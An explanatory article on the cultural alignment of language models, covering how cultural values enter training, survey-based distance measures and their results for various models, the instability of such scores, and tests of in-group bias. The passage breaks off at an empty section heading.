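# Cultural alignment of AI systems: the risks of tying a model's values to one national or community culture

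## What does it mean to align an AI system with a culture?

Cultural alignment means making an AI system's knowledge, manners or values fit those of a particular nation or community. It is a branch of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values people intend. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers use the term for tests of whether a model recognises local foods and holidays, whether it can tell good manners from bad in a given country, and whether it answers opinion surveys the way that country's people do.

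Definitions of cultural alignment differ in scope. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) describes a system aligned with a culture as one whose responses reflect "the values, opinions, and knowledge relevant to that culture". *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on values and the norms based on them. Its target is a model whose responses, across many culturally sensitive situations, match the spread of value judgements in a community. If the community is split on a question, the model's answers should be split too. Whether an argument for or against cultural alignment holds depends a good deal on which definition it uses.

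### How a culture gets into a model

A language model acquires its behaviour in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. It absorbs the patterns in that text without anyone choosing its values. If most passages about weddings mention a white dress, for example, the model becomes likely to mention one too. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers to sample requests. This is often followed by preference optimisation, in which a rater chooses between two answers to the same request and developers train the model to make answers like the preferred one more probable.

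Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, distinguish "knowledge bias", which comes from the pretraining text, from "alignment bias", which comes from post-training. The people behind the data are unevenly spread in both cases. Web scraping misses groups with limited or no internet access, whom Mihalcea and colleagues put at 37% of the world's population. For raters, they cite a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, where 75% of annotators came from the United States and 16% from India. Those figures are old, and some popular preference data now rely on ratings by another AI model, which raises the same question about the people behind that model's training data.

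In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets and estimate how much cultural content each stage of training contains. About 65% of the samples from a pretraining corpus had cultural content, compared with 12% in a fine-tuning set, 18% in a preference set and under 1% in a set that teaches step-by-step reasoning. The later sets lean heavily towards mathematics and technology. The exact figures deserve caution because the researchers took the same number of documents from every language except English, which probably makes their pretraining sample more multilingual than most real ones, and because human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural. Still, the drop is large, and models see rather little cultural content while they are learning how to treat users.

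A small amount of data can change a model's values considerably, though. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that models took on topics such as immigration and abortion during post-training. Fine-tuning changed the stances early and fast. Preference optimisation then changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the dataset. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a small Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, that probability hardly changed, and the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Alpaca was made to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can pick up a cultural default from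 data meant for another purpose. A cultural default is the culture whose values a model's answers most resemble when no one has specified a culture.

Lopsided data can also produce a model more lopsided than the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, Democrats and Republicans for instance. They built training sets in which a share *p* of the examples gave the first group's answer and the rest gave the second's, with *p* running from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. They then scored each trained model by

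n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ count the questions on which the model's answer matches the first and the second group's majority. A model that merely mirrored its data would score *p*. On questions that the training had covered, models that answered directly overshot: whichever group had the larger share of the data got a still larger share of the answers. The lean also carried over, more weakly, to questions that the training had left out. Letting the models reason before they answered brought the scores back close to *p*. All the groups were American, by party, education or religion, so the step to national cultures is an inference, but nothing in the mechanism seems to depend on what divides the groups.

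Developers can align a model with a particular culture in two main ways. Cultural fine-tuning trains the model further on data from that culture, such as survey answers. Cultural prompting tells an unmodified model to answer as a person from a given country would. Prompting takes little effort, but the result changes with the form of the question. When Bravansky and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone from China, its similarity to real Chinese answers was 0.60 if it gave only a choice and 0.68 if it reasoned first. Findings about cultural defaults that nobody chose do not necessarily apply to models deliberately aligned in either way.

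### What counts as a culture

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers used stand-ins for it, most often region (37 of 90 papers) or language (35).

Nationality is a convenient way to define a culture because surveys and laws are organized by country, but national borders are political and group different people together. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) points to SeaExam, a benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Even a label for a single country hides its ethnic and religious differences and doesn't account for people who have moved abroad. *Global AI cultures* (Natale, Biggio and Arora, 2025) draws on the critic Raymond Williams, who insisted on "cultures" in the plural and included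 the social and economic groups within a nation among them.

Language doesn't identify a single culture either. In the Arabic part of the pretraining corpus that Sahu and colleagues labelled, Egypt accounted for 19% of the cultural content that had a location and Saudi Arabia for 11%, while Morocco, Iraq and Syria had noticeably smaller shares. A model that fits "Arabic culture" could fit the culture of any of these countries, or none of them.

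Survey values come closer to what people usually mean by a culture's outlook. The World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs and values, gives developers numerical targets, but these don't capture how people apply their values in practice. Yao and colleagues gave standard value questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and also asked them which values they would put first in concrete situations, such as a family dispute. The questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted people's priorities in those situations, and a priority could reverse from one topic to another.

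The remaining approach treats culture as something people do together. Its proponents usually cite the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who made "thick description" central to his discipline in 1973. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells the example behind the term, which comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A contracting eyelid may be a twitch, a wink, or a parody of somebody else's wink, and nobody could tell which from a thin description, which records only the muscle movement. A thick description adds the intention and the shared convention. Geertz applied the idea to cockfights in Bali, where a man might bet a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that was plainly outmatched. The bet was foolish as gambling, but it made sense to everyone present as a show of allegiance and a way to save face.

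Two people can give the same survey answer and mean different things by it. Both may agree strongly that children should look after their ageing parents, while one pictures a shared house and the other a monthly bank transfer. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, conclude that a model cannot be culturally aligned in general, only in a particular exchange, when its answer picks up the cultural cues in what the user wrote. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, criticise systems that mine the web for statements of the form "in this group, that belief is widely accepted". They argue that these systems mostly collect what is said about a group, which amounts to stereotypes.

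This criticism is convincing, but it gives engineers little guidance. Anthropological fieldwork takes one to three years, and Schmer-Galunder concedes that it is impractical here. Engineers also can't derive a training score from an account of culture as always contested and changing. Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest goal, localisation, which means fitting a system to the people who will use it in a given setting. Most developers instead rely on countries and questionnaires, so "aligned with Japan" tends to mean "closer to the typical answers of Japanese respondents". This target easily excludes Japanese people who disagree with the typical answer.

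### One request, three targets

"Cultural alignment" can mean that a model knows a culture, adapts its manners and assumptions to it, or adopts its values as the model's own. An everyday request shows how much these differ. Suppose a woman writes that her mother is 79, lives alone and has begun to forget her medicines. The daughter works full-time in another city and asks what she should do. She lives in a country where most people expect children to take ageing parents into their homes.

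A model with *knowledge* of the culture can explain to her what the relatives will probably expect, how neighbours may view a care home, what the law requires of children and which public services exist. It could give the same account to a foreign student writing an essay.

A model that *adapts* to the culture uses this knowledge without being asked. It writes in the right register, assumes that brothers, sisters and in-laws have a say, and mentions the option of the mother moving in before it mentions a care home. If it does suggest a care home, it also suggests how to bring up the subject without shaming anyone. These are only starting assumptions, and the advice changes if the daughter adds that her mother used to beat her or that she finds the custom unjust.

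A model that has *adopted* the culture's values treats taking the mother in as what a good daughter does. The job in the other city counts as an obstacle, the care home as a failure, and a brother who refuses to help as in the wrong. The daughter's objections carry less weight because the model's judgement no longer rests on what she values.

All three models might recommend that the mother move in, so the recommendation alone is not enough to identify a model's target. Yao and colleagues note that people with different value priorities can also give similar answers, so they ask participants for their priorities directly. The difference between the models shows when the circumstances change or when the person asking does not share the custom.

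The line between adapting to a culture and adopting its values is not always sharp. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) oppose aligning AI with people's aggregated preferences, but they want models to adapt to local language, formality and unstated context. For example, someone who asks whether a contract is enforceable needs an answer for the right country. They also call advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age "incompetent, not principled", and they would let recommendations differ wherever no outside standard settles a trade-off, such as the one between individualism and collectivism. This goes beyond adapting to manners, but the model has not adopted the culture's values as long as the weight on family comes from the user and the user can remove it.

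Not every user wants adaptation. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which speakers of regional and ethnic dialects wanted a system to understand their dialect but not to speak it.

### The case for cultural alignment

Supporters of cultural alignment usually argue first that it makes models more useful. Advice based on wrong assumptions about family, law or money is bad, whatever one thinks about values. In *Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, Vukosi Marivate, who chairs data science at the University of Pretoria, says that widely used models often give people in much of the world irrelevant or wrong answers. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Institute for Technology & Society in Rio de Janeiro, adds that a user in Senegal is likely to see the country through the French language and colonial history.

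Fairness is another concern. Mihalcea and colleagues imagine an eleven-year-old Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu, on the ground that he played a significant role in the country's history. A model could give that answer if it was trained on plenty of text *about* Romania but too little by Romanians. The case is invented, but Adilazuarda and colleagues report that nearly all the studies they surveyed found that models favour Western culture or English, or work better for them. Yao and colleagues add a reason to work at the level of communities, even within pluralistic alignment, which tries to serve many value systems rather than one. Tailoring a model to each person takes a lot of data about that person. One person's preferences also do not settle how to behave where other people's expectations count, as in the daughter's situation.

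Cultural alignment can also mean that communities govern the development of AI themselves. In the Masakhane Research Foundation, a language-technology network with over 1,000 participants from 30 African countries, local communities run the research. India's government launched BharatGen in September 2024. According to Communications of the ACM, Indic languages made up a quarter of the training data for its first model, compared with roughly 0.01% for large mainstream models. Natale and colleagues argue that control includes the right to stay out, since some indigenous communities in Latin America and the Pacific may not want their data in commercial models at all. Leaving culture alone is open to a fair objection, because a model that nobody has aligned with a culture still has a default set by somebody else's data.

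These arguments do not all support the same kind of alignment. The usefulness argument supports giving a model cultural knowledge and the ability to adapt, but has little bearing on the model's own values. The same is true of most of the fairness argument, although a people whose moral outlook no model shares could reasonably say that it is unrepresented. The self-government argument applies most directly to values, because a community that runs its own tools may also decide what values they should have. But this assumes that the community can decide, and Communications of the ACM reports that disputes can arise over who should govern such a model and what it should contain.

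### Why adopted values carry the most risk

Tying a model to one culture brings three risks. The first is in-group preference, which means judging or treating members of one's own group better because they are members. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) argues that models most plausibly learn this habit from training text full of people who trust insiders and doubt outsiders. The second is tacit norms, rules that a group follows and enforces without stating them. An outsider, meaning anyone the model affects who does not belong to the culture, can break these rules without having had a chance to learn them. The third is institutional ideology, the beliefs about who should rule, decide or benefit that are built into the routine practice of states, media and firms. A model can absorb these beliefs as if they were plain fact.

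A model that knows a culture will know about its favouritism, but it can describe favouritism without practising it. An adapted model may go along with a custom for a user who shares it, which is less innocent. But once the values are the model's own, it applies them to everybody, including people who never chose the culture, such as the foreign carer the daughter might hire, if the model is sorting the applications. Kazeev and Phan describe how this favouritism could reinforce itself. Where institutions work badly, favouring one's own people is often sensible, and the habit then helps to keep the institutions bad. A model with the local values would give large numbers of people fluent justifications and ready-made scripts for the habit. Kazeev and Phan draw their evidence from comparative history and economics, not from tests on models, so it is a reason to look for the effect rather than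 proof of it.

Adopted values are also hard to confine. Liu and colleagues trained a lean into their models, and it spread to questions the training had not covered. It also passed to smaller models trained on the original models' outputs on ordinary tasks, which included no explicit opinion questions. A developer who wants a model to follow one community's view of family duty may therefore get that community's leanings on other matters too, in products the developer never meant to align with any community.

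## Whose values do current models express, and how is that measured?

Most of what researchers know about the values of language models comes from giving the models questionnaires written for people. Nearly all the models tested are general-purpose products not tuned to match a particular country. The results therefore describe the models' cultural defaults and how far cultural prompting can shift them.

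### From survey answers to a distance

The standard method starts with a survey that large samples of people in many countries have already answered. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. One asks whether greater respect for authority would be good, bad, or something the respondent would not mind. The researchers told the model that it was "an average human being" responding to a survey and allowed it to answer only with a number or a listed option. Because small changes in wording can change a model's answers, they averaged the results over ten versions of the instruction ("typical person", "world citizen" and so on).

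The answers then need a common scale, since one question may run from 1 to 4 and another from 1 to 10. The simplest way is to rescale each answer so that it lies between 0 and 1:

rescaled answer = (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option).

The distance between a model *m* and a country *c* over *n* questions is then

d(m, c) = √[(m₁ − c₁)² + (m₂ − c₂)² + … + (mₙ − cₙ)²],

where mᵢ is the model's rescaled answer to question *i* and cᵢ is the country's average. A smaller distance counts as closer alignment.

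Here is an invented example with two countries and three questions. Each cell gives the average answer and, after the arrow, its rescaled value.

| Question | Model | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More respect for authority (1 good, 3 bad) | 2.4 → 0.7 | 2.2 → 0.6 | 1.2 → 0.1 |
| Happiness (1 very happy, 4 not at all happy) | 1.9 → 0.3 | 2.2 → 0.4 | 2.2 → 0.4 |
| Divorce (1 never justifiable, 10 always) | 8.2 → 0.8 | 7.3 → 0.7 | 2.8 → 0.2 |

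The distance to country A is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17, and the distance to country B is √(0.6² + 0.1² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85. Of these two countries, A is the model's cultural default. Suppose a researcher then tells the model to answer as a person from B, and its rescaled answers become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The distance to B drops to √(0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, so the researcher would report that cultural prompting worked.

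Tao and colleagues first reduce the ten answers to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers along which people differ most. This gives the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a standard tool in political science. One axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality). The other runs from traditional to secular values. Each country and the model are points on the map, and the formula above, with *n* = 2, gives the distance between the model and a country.

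Some researchers compare models with individual survey respondents instead of national averages. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) gave each model the age, sex, class, education, marital status and region of a real respondent and asked it to answer as that person. On a question with *k* ordered options, the model scores 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (k − 1). GPT-3.5 averaged 65% for Americans and 49% for Egyptians. Asking in Arabic instead of English raised its score for Egyptians from 47% to 50%.

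### Which countries do the models resemble?

Tao and colleagues applied their method to 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in 2024. Those models are now outdated, but much of the later research followed the study's approach. When the prompt named no country, all five models were near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The distance from GPT-4o was 0.20 for Finland and 4.10 for Jordan. The models leaned towards self-expression to a similar degree but differed more on the secular-traditional axis, where GPT-4o was fairly secular and GPT-4-turbo more traditional. "Western" therefore describes their default values only loosely.

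Cultural prompting, which tells a model that it was born and lives in a given country, moved GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey for 71% of countries and GPT-4-turbo's for 81%. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For the other countries, prompting made no difference or made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94, and its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Its closeness to Finland without the prompt was probably a coincidence of position on the map and owed little to any knowledge of what Finns think.

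*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on five open-weight models, which anyone can download. These also clustered on the self-expression side of the map. Adding "You are a citizen of" a named country to the prompt cut the average distance for all five, for example from 2.22 to 0.97 for Llama 3.3 and from 3.15 to 1.78 for the larger GPT-OSS model.

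A different questionnaire gives more mixed results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared eight models with six countries (China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States). They used 24 questions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which yield six scores for traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. When the prompt named no country, five models came closest to the United States, among them GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six. Because the comparison covered only these countries, it doesn't show whether the five models closest to the United States are even closer to a country outside the list, such as Finland.

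Cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models, by about 24% for DeepSeek-V3.1 but under 4% for GPT-4.1. It increased the distance for the eighth, Llama 3.1, by more than a quarter. Oddly, every model that Luther and Brown prompted to answer as French gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's country of origin affects the values it expresses. Ten Chinese and ten American models answered 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The study then compared each model's pattern of high and low ratings with the patterns of Chinese and American respondents, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns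 match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was higher by about 0.30 on average, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, also narrowed the gap only slightly. A few topics account for much of the difference. Models and Americans are more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents are, and less accepting of corporal punishment. On the moral questionnaire, the difference comes from care, the concern to avoid hurting others, which models and Americans rate very highly and Chinese respondents rate about average.

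Haslett and colleagues suggest that the developers' training for "harmlessness" raises the care ratings. They also point to the large share of English on the web and to Chinese firms possibly training on the output of American models. These explanations are guesses, since the companies do not publish their training data. The World Values Survey half of the study is more convincing because the moral questionnaire is poor at telling the two populations apart. On that questionnaire, the average Chinese answers resembled individual Americans slightly more than they resembled individual Chinese people.

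The American lean also varies by language. Without naming a country, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked six models from Google and OpenAI, in four languages, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. They then compared the share in favour with the real share. All six models matched American opinion better than local opinion in English, five did so in Dutch and three in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. Studies disagree about how much language matters. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that switching the prompt's language can markedly improve the match with the corresponding country, a more optimistic result than that of Haslett and colleagues.

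### Advice to users, and the case of Japan

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in surveys, so *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that models give. The April 2026 audit put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. In one, a newly married woman's husband wants her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child with ageing parents is offered a job abroad. Some prompts were in the local language, some added a sentence such as "I am from India", and some did both.

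Two other language models then rated each piece of advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata matched every dilemma to a World Values Survey question, converted the country's average answer to the same scale, and subtracted it:

gap = rating of the advice − survey benchmark.

A positive gap means that the advice is more individualist than the country's survey answers. Across 840 responses, the average gap was +0.76. It was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan, the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers. The individualist lean was strongest on marriage and women's careers. It reversed when a user wanted to challenge a manager, where the models advised more deference than the survey answers would predict.

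The models gave Nigerian and Japanese users similar advice, which scored about 3.9 and 3.7 respectively when averaged over the types of prompt. The gaps differ mainly because the benchmarks do, at about 2.1 for Nigeria and 4.1 for Japan. Indian users got noticeably different advice, averaging about 3.0, the middle of the scale.

A model may see Japan as more traditional than Japanese people's survey answers suggest. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to training text, particularly English-language media, that carries an old picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, while Japanese survey respondents are rather secular and tolerant of divorce. This explanation fits the way pretraining works, since foreigners have written a great deal about Japanese duty, rank and company loyalty, but hardly anyone writes about ordinary office workers who aren't religious and don't object to divorce.

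Two other results support this explanation. Advice in Japanese with no country named scored 3.90, but advice in English to someone who wrote "I am from Japan" scored 3.50, perhaps because naming the country triggered the stereotype. Naming the country had a similar effect for most nationalities, but for Japan it moved the advice away from the survey results instead of towards them. When Luther and Brown told models to be Japanese, the models' answers were unusually strict about company rules and gave free time so little importance that they scored below Japan's actual score for indulgence.

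It is less clear whether the picture is out of date or was never accurate. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) describes a test that could help settle this. The test compares a model's picture of each of 40 countries with successive waves of the World Values Survey to find the closest match. If the picture of Japan is merely out of date, it should match some earlier wave, whereas a stereotype might match none.

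The size of the Japanese gap is much less certain than its direction. Four of Japan's ten benchmarks are 5.00, the top of the scale, so on those dilemmas the gap could only be zero or negative. Nigeria's figure has the opposite problem, with four benchmarks at or near 1. The benchmarks themselves look doubtful, because a national average reaches the end of an answer scale only if every respondent picks the same extreme option, which does not happen with questions about religion or marriage. The conversion most likely stretched the differences between countries. The audit also labels question 45 of the survey "divorce", but Haslett and colleagues, using the same wave, give divorce as question 185.

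The evidence still supports a more modest claim, that three leading models gave advice on the individualist side of the scale to almost everyone, whatever country they named. This finding depends on language models as judges, which may share the individualist lean and agreed with each other only moderately (a correlation of 0.58).

### Do the scores measure anything stable?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise a more basic objection, that question format accounts for much of what these tests measure. They put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied only whether the options were in ascending or descending order and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, countries differ from one another on these questions by a standard deviation of 0.114.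 Changing the format often shifted the models' answers by more than that. In the worked example above, the model differed from country A by only 0.1 on each question, so reversing the options could easily have changed its score.

Some questionnaires amplify such shifts. Hofstede's formula for individualism is

35(m₄ − m₁) + 35(m₉ − m₆) + C,

where mᵢ is the average answer to question *i* and *C* is a constant that centres the scale. If a model's average on one five-point question moves by half a point, the score moves by 17.5. Luther and Brown count a model as strongly aligned with a country when the two differ by less than 15 points per trait on average.

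Khan and colleagues also tested a task closer to real use. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which applicant they preferred. Requiring an explanation before the answer greatly changed preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks (an effect of 0.77) but barely changed preferences about power distance (0.015). The instability therefore varies by trait, and some traits may be measurable where others are not.

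Another experiment re-examined earlier evidence that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When given a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. This shows how strongly forced choices can create apparent preferences, but it doesn't quite prove that the model is impartial, because some tasks, such as ranking job applicants, offer no neutral option.

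Their other two complaints are weaker. They found that a few cultural traits do not predict the rest, but this was just as true of the human data. They also found that models told to answer as people from a given country were on average 6.1 times as far from real national answers as those answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.9, which is still a failure but shows that its size depends on the prompt. Averaging may also explain some of the gap, since the mean of a thousand people's answers usually falls between points on the scale, while a model has to pick one point.

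Researchers usually guard against this by averaging over many wordings. Tao and colleagues did so and saw no systematic pattern across their ten versions. But those versions varied only the description of the respondent, not the order and form of the options, where Khan and colleagues found the problem. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which repeats the cultural mapping with 88 countries, varies both the tone and the wording of the instructions.

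A better reply is that if format were all that mattered, different teams would find models closest to different parts of the world. Instead, several teams using different surveys, models and scoring rules mostly found that models lean towards the United States and northern Europe, with exceptions such as Llama 3.1's closeness to Iran. A flaw common to their methods could still produce this agreement. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) identifies one possible flaw, which is that models' descriptions of all countries cluster near the middle of the scale. A country whose people give middling answers will then look well represented, even though the model has learned nothing particular about it.

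Other researchers think the standard tests make models look worse than they are. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou confirm that reordering multiple-choice options changes models' answers, but find closer cultural alignment when models can answer freely. In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out that producing a group's typical answers is harder than recognising them, so a poor imitation may be due to the difficulty of the task rather than bias.

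Rystrøm and colleagues measured models' consistency by asking about the same topics repeatedly and correlating each model's answers with its own earlier ones. The models were less consistent than resampled groups of human respondents, whose correlations ran from 0.66 to 0.84. A model's consistency predicted how well it matched a population's values better than its skill in the language did. Newer models may therefore seem more culturally aligned partly because they answer more consistently.

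Khan and colleagues ask researchers to register their designs in advance and try to break their own results, but they do not call such evaluations fundamentally invalid. Until these practices are common, large differences deserve some trust and small ones very little. Reordering the answer options probably could not turn GPT-4o's distance of 4.10 from Jordan into its 0.20 from Finland, but the difference between Finland's 0.20 and Andorra's 0.21 is too small to interpret.

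### What an average leaves out

Even a perfectly stable distance would hide disagreement within a country. In the worked example, country B averaged 2.8 on divorce. That average could come from nearly everyone answering about 3, or from 80% answering 1 and 20% answering 10. A model that always answers 3 scores equally well in both cases, though in the second case nobody gives that answer.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, address this with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for working out how far a group shares one outlook. It begins with a table of respondents and their answers, and computes how strongly each pair of respondents agrees across all the questions. It then looks for the single pattern of answers that best accounts for this agreement. The share that the pattern explains is

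VE = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N),

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of agreements, from largest to smallest, and *N* is the number of respondents. A high VE means that one shared outlook explains most of the agreement. The method also estimates the group's consensus answers, giving more weight to people who fit the shared pattern well.

Pothugunta and Lalor did this for real respondents in ten countries, on 12 topics. They repeated it with ten models standing in for each country's population, each prompted in six ways to answer for that country. They then compared the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match, and subtracted the people's VE from the models' VE. The difference is positive when the models agree among themselves more than the people do.

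In the five ethnically mixed countries, the models' consensus answers on religion matched the people's on every question, but the models' VE was 0.17 higher. The models had the majority view right but overstated how widely people share it. On science and technology in the same countries, the consensus answers matched on only 36% of questions and the models' VE was 0.20 higher, so the models largely agreed with one another on answers that the people did not give. On happiness in the five more homogeneous countries, the models' VE was instead 0.31 lower than the people's.

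Some of the excess agreement comes from the study's design. Five of the ten models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen, and Pothugunta and Lalor switched off the randomness in the models' answers. Sixty such "respondents" are bound to resemble one another more than sixty strangers would. We therefore cannot tell from the figures how much variety a single model would show if a developer tried to elicit it. But the figures do show that a model can be accurate about the majority without being accurate about the spread of answers, and the standard distance rewards only accuracy about the majority.

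### From a score to behaviour in use

A low distance means that a model's answers to these questions, asked in this form, are close to a country's average. People's answers to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. Even for people, Yao and colleagues found that questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted priorities in concrete situations.

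There is also some doubt about whether the answers express the model's own values. A model told to be "an average human being" may instead be estimating humanity's opinions, and doing so poorly. If it is told to be Jordanian, its score measures how well it can portray Jordanians. A good score is evidence of cultural knowledge, and perhaps of an ability to adapt, but it is hardly evidence that the model has adopted Jordanian values and would apply them to everyone it deals with.

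Developers are more likely to mistake the score for the goal when they optimise for it. Eren and colleagues used software to rewrite the cultural prompt repeatedly and reduce the distance. For Llama 4, the best version cut it from 2.01 to 0.82 on countries not used for tuning. They caution that this may not mean the model behaves suitably in conversation or document analysis, which they did not test. A prompt could change a model's answers to ten multiple-choice questions without changing its advice about marriage or money.

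*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) measures which parts of a culture models emphasise, rather than the values they express in surveys. The researchers took what people in nine countries had named as the most important things about their own culture and sorted the replies into 11 categories, such as cuisine, architecture and customs. They then compared the mix with what three models emphasised when describing the same countries. The match worsened with cultural distance from the United States for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three models' errors were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.97. This might reflect common training data, and might also arise because chatbots write long answers that touch on most of the categories, while people name one or two things.

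For most users, the results without cultural prompting matter more than the results with it. As Rystrøm and colleagues note, people seldom tell a chatbot their nationality, so cultural prompting helps them only if a developer adds their country to the prompt. A developer who does this for a hiring tool or an advice line would learn more from testing it on job applications or requests for advice, from both locals and outsiders, than from its position on the cultural map.

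## Does a model tied to one group favour that group?

The psychologist Henri Tajfel found in 1970 that people favour their own group even when only an arbitrary label separates it from another (recounted in *Truth or Tribe*, 2026).

A language model belongs to no group, so any partiality has to come from its training or its instructions. One likely source is pretraining on text by people who favour their own side, especially text from party activists or state media. Post-training can add more partiality, because raters may mark down answers that blame their country, and developers decide which answers about their own government are acceptable. A user or a company can also give a model an identity, such as a loyal citizen of some country.

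Whether a model is describing favouritism or practising it can depend on the question. If a village council asks which of two builders the villagers would hire, and the model names the mayor's cousin, that may be a correct description. If the council asks which builder made the better bid, and the model puts the cousin first because he is local, the model is practising favouritism, and the other builder loses the work. A model playing a character falls between the two, because it describes how such a person might judge but does so in the first person, and its answers affect others once somebody uses them to make a decision.

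### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A separate program then classed each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could simply continue the phrase, 52 wrote positive sentences more often after "We are", and 50 wrote negative sentences more often after "They are". Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) For sentences written by people on the web, the corresponding figures were 68% and 70%. The differences were smaller in models trained on human preferences.

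These models are now old, and the "we" in the test doesn't refer to any specific group. Much of the web text that begins with "We are" comes from firms and clubs introducing themselves, and one of the models produced "a group of talented young people". So a model that has only learned how people talk about themselves will look partial on this test.

Hu and colleagues also trained several small models further on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence about "we" were 86% higher than for "they", and the odds of a negative sentence about "they" were 83% higher than for "we". Afterwards they were 361% and 550% higher, so hostility grew more than warmth did. When the researchers removed both the positive sentences about "we" and the negative ones about "they" from the tweets, GPT-2 ended up about as partial as it had been before the training,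 or less so. The increase therefore came largely from sentences that a developer could identify and filter out. Partisan tweets are an extreme case, and training on a nation's survey answers or folk tales might have a much weaker effect.

In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in Mandarin and found the same pattern as in English in all ten Chinese models they tested. In tuned models such as DeepSeek-V3, the odds of both warmth and hostility were about 40% higher. They add in the published version (2026) that instruction tuning often narrows the gap in sentiment but has less effect on the gap in toxic language.

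### Models with an assigned identity

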